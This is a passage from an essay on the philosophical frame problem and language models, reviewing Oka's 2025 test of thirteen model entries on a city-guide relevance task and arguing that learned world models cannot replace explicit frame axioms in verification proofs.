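Much of the dispute depends on what would count as success. Miracchi, in *Updating the Frame Problem*, asks how to design a machine that uses information competently in the tasks that intelligent agents reliably perform. By that standard, success comes in degrees, and language models have made a lot of progress. Dennett also wanted to know how people manage it, and a network that behaves well doesn't explain that. Nicholas Shea recently attempted an explanation in his book *Concepts at the Interface*. As Heemskerk and Piccinini describe it in *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, people use concepts partly to solve the frame problem and partly to get around it, by combining general reasoning with special-purpose systems. If people partly get around the problem, it seems unfair to demand that a machine solve it completely.

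### Thirteen models and a trip to the library

Oka (2025) tested 12 language models on the frame problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. One model was tested in two versions, making 13 entries. Each model acted as a city guide and received ten facts about the city, including that children were playing in the square, trains were running late, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and mimosa was in bloom in the park. A visitor wanted to go to the library. The model had to sort the facts that affected the route from those it could ignore, and suggest a way there. The same prompt then added that construction work had closed the path near the café and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards.

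Each model answered five times, without examples to follow. ChatGPT 4o then scored each answer from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including the choice of relevant information, adaptability and the quality of the route, for a maximum of 60 points.

| | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
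| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Phi 3, compressed to 8 bits | 19.0 | 19 |
| TinyLlama, versions 0.2 and 1.0 | 10.0 each | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 0–11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 | 0–13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 0–5 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 | 0 |

Oka concludes that some commercial models are beginning to give substantial answers to a problem that theorists had considered very hard. The gap between the commercial models and the small open ones is too large to be an accident of marking, but the smaller differences are much less informative. The model that marked the answers was also one of the models tested. Although the answers were labelled with numbers instead of model names, its marking could still have been biased towards its own style. Oka describes the answers from the two versions of Phi 3 as superficially identical, yet their scores differ by nine points.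 Phi 3 and TinyLlama each gave the same answer in all five trials, so the repeats added no information. Oka acknowledges that relying on a single model as marker is a limitation and recommends human markers.

More seriously, the prompt doesn't give the library's location, or the position of anything else relative to it. Nobody can tell whether the unstable building is on the way, so there is no correct route to check an answer against. The marker could judge only whether the reasoning sounded sensible.

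The task also leaves out what made the philosophers' problem hard. R1D1 had to find one fact in everything it knew, whereas the guide sorts ten facts that somebody had already picked. The task doesn't test whether a model would have brought up the unstable building if the list hadn't mentioned it. One good answer shows that a model can produce a sensible judgement of relevance for one situation, in one wording. It doesn't show that the model would act on that judgement while controlling a robot, or that it would judge the same way again. ChatGPT 4o's five answers to the same prompt did not all treat the flashing windows in a distant building the same way.

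A harder test could keep the facts fixed and change the goal, to check whether the model then uses different facts. It could also hide one important fact among thousands, or leave it out and check whether the model's response requests it. No later test of language models seems to address the philosophical frame problem by name. The models Oka tested are also well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are not an upper bound for current models.

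### What a proof needs from a predictor

Even if current models judge relevance very well, a verifier cannot take their predictions about unchanged facts as given, because those predictions lack what Reiter's axiom for the burner contributes to a proof. The axiom is meant to list everything that can light the burner. It may be false, but the proof can use it as a premise, and whoever relies on the certificate can read it and object.

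A network that predicts burners correctly contains no such premise, though it behaves in nearly every case as if the premise were true. The verifier has to establish the premise from the weights, by bounding the network's output over a whole region of latent states. With a learned model, nobody has to write frame axioms stating what each action leaves unchanged, but verification is harder without them because the proof would have used them.

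Even a perfect bound covers only the represented variables, whereas a certificate has to hold for every value the omitted ones can take. Accurate predictions on recorded cases support this only for the values that were recorded. If the model omits 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a forklift is near or the floor is wet, these can combine in 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) ways, and a million recorded transitions cover less than 0.1% of them. Induction from the recorded cases can make a claim about all cases plausible but can't prove it, even though most combinations are surely harmless and a good model generalises well to unrecorded ones.

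The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction. The view was controversial, and Dennett had already rejected it, arguing that a robot with perfect knowledge could still fail to use it in time. Learned world models make Fetzer's view more plausible. Their knowledge is already in a form that produces predictions, which reduces Dennett's difficulty and leaves the inductive question of whether the learned regularities hold in situations unlike the training data.

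A written axiom may be no more certain than a learned model, so a learned model that is wrong less often should give a better guarantee, provided that somebody can estimate its error rate in the situations that the robot's plans lead to. The model's commonsense knowledge may make that rate small, but it doesn't provide an estimate of it.

### People have no guarantee either

The best defence of learned models starts from the limits of human planning. Dennett admits that very intelligent people overlook large flaws in their plans that are obvious in hindsight. If people seldom get trapped by their own plans, this may be less because they plan well than because they remember stories about people who did get trapped, and check their progress often. No engineer can prove that a world model includes every relevant variable. A language model has learned from far more accounts of kitchens, warehouses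 and accidents than any engineer could read, so it may well identify a relevant variable, such as a forklift in a warehouse, before an engineer does.

This supports the claim that training gives models a sense of relevance, at least in the practical sense that their judgement may be as good as people's or better. It also answers the objection that models lack a guarantee, since people lack one too. But it doesn't support the claim that a verifier may rely on models, because even a better judge of relevance can be wrong, and using one doesn't prove that the list is complete.

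The defence does give a good reason to use models to generate candidate variables. If a model's output includes the possibility that forklifts use the aisle, somebody can go and look, and repair the proof if they do. A mistaken candidate wastes only an afternoon. But when the model generates no more candidates, nobody can check in the same way that none are missing.

Suppose engineers have a 20% chance of overlooking each relevant variable, a language model has a 10% chance, and these failures are independent. Together they miss a given variable only 2% of the time, a tenth of the engineers' rate. But if 50 variables are relevant, the chance that they find all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to miss each variable no more than about once in a thousand times.

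It is also optimistic to assume that language models and engineers overlook variables independently, because language models learn largely from what people have written. A language model trained only on texts from before anyone had described memory rows disturbing their neighbours would probably have assumed, as engineers did, that reading a row leaves the others unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured how often engineers and language models overlook the same variables. A study could collect past models that failed because they lacked a variable, hide the later history, and ask both engineers and language models what was missing.
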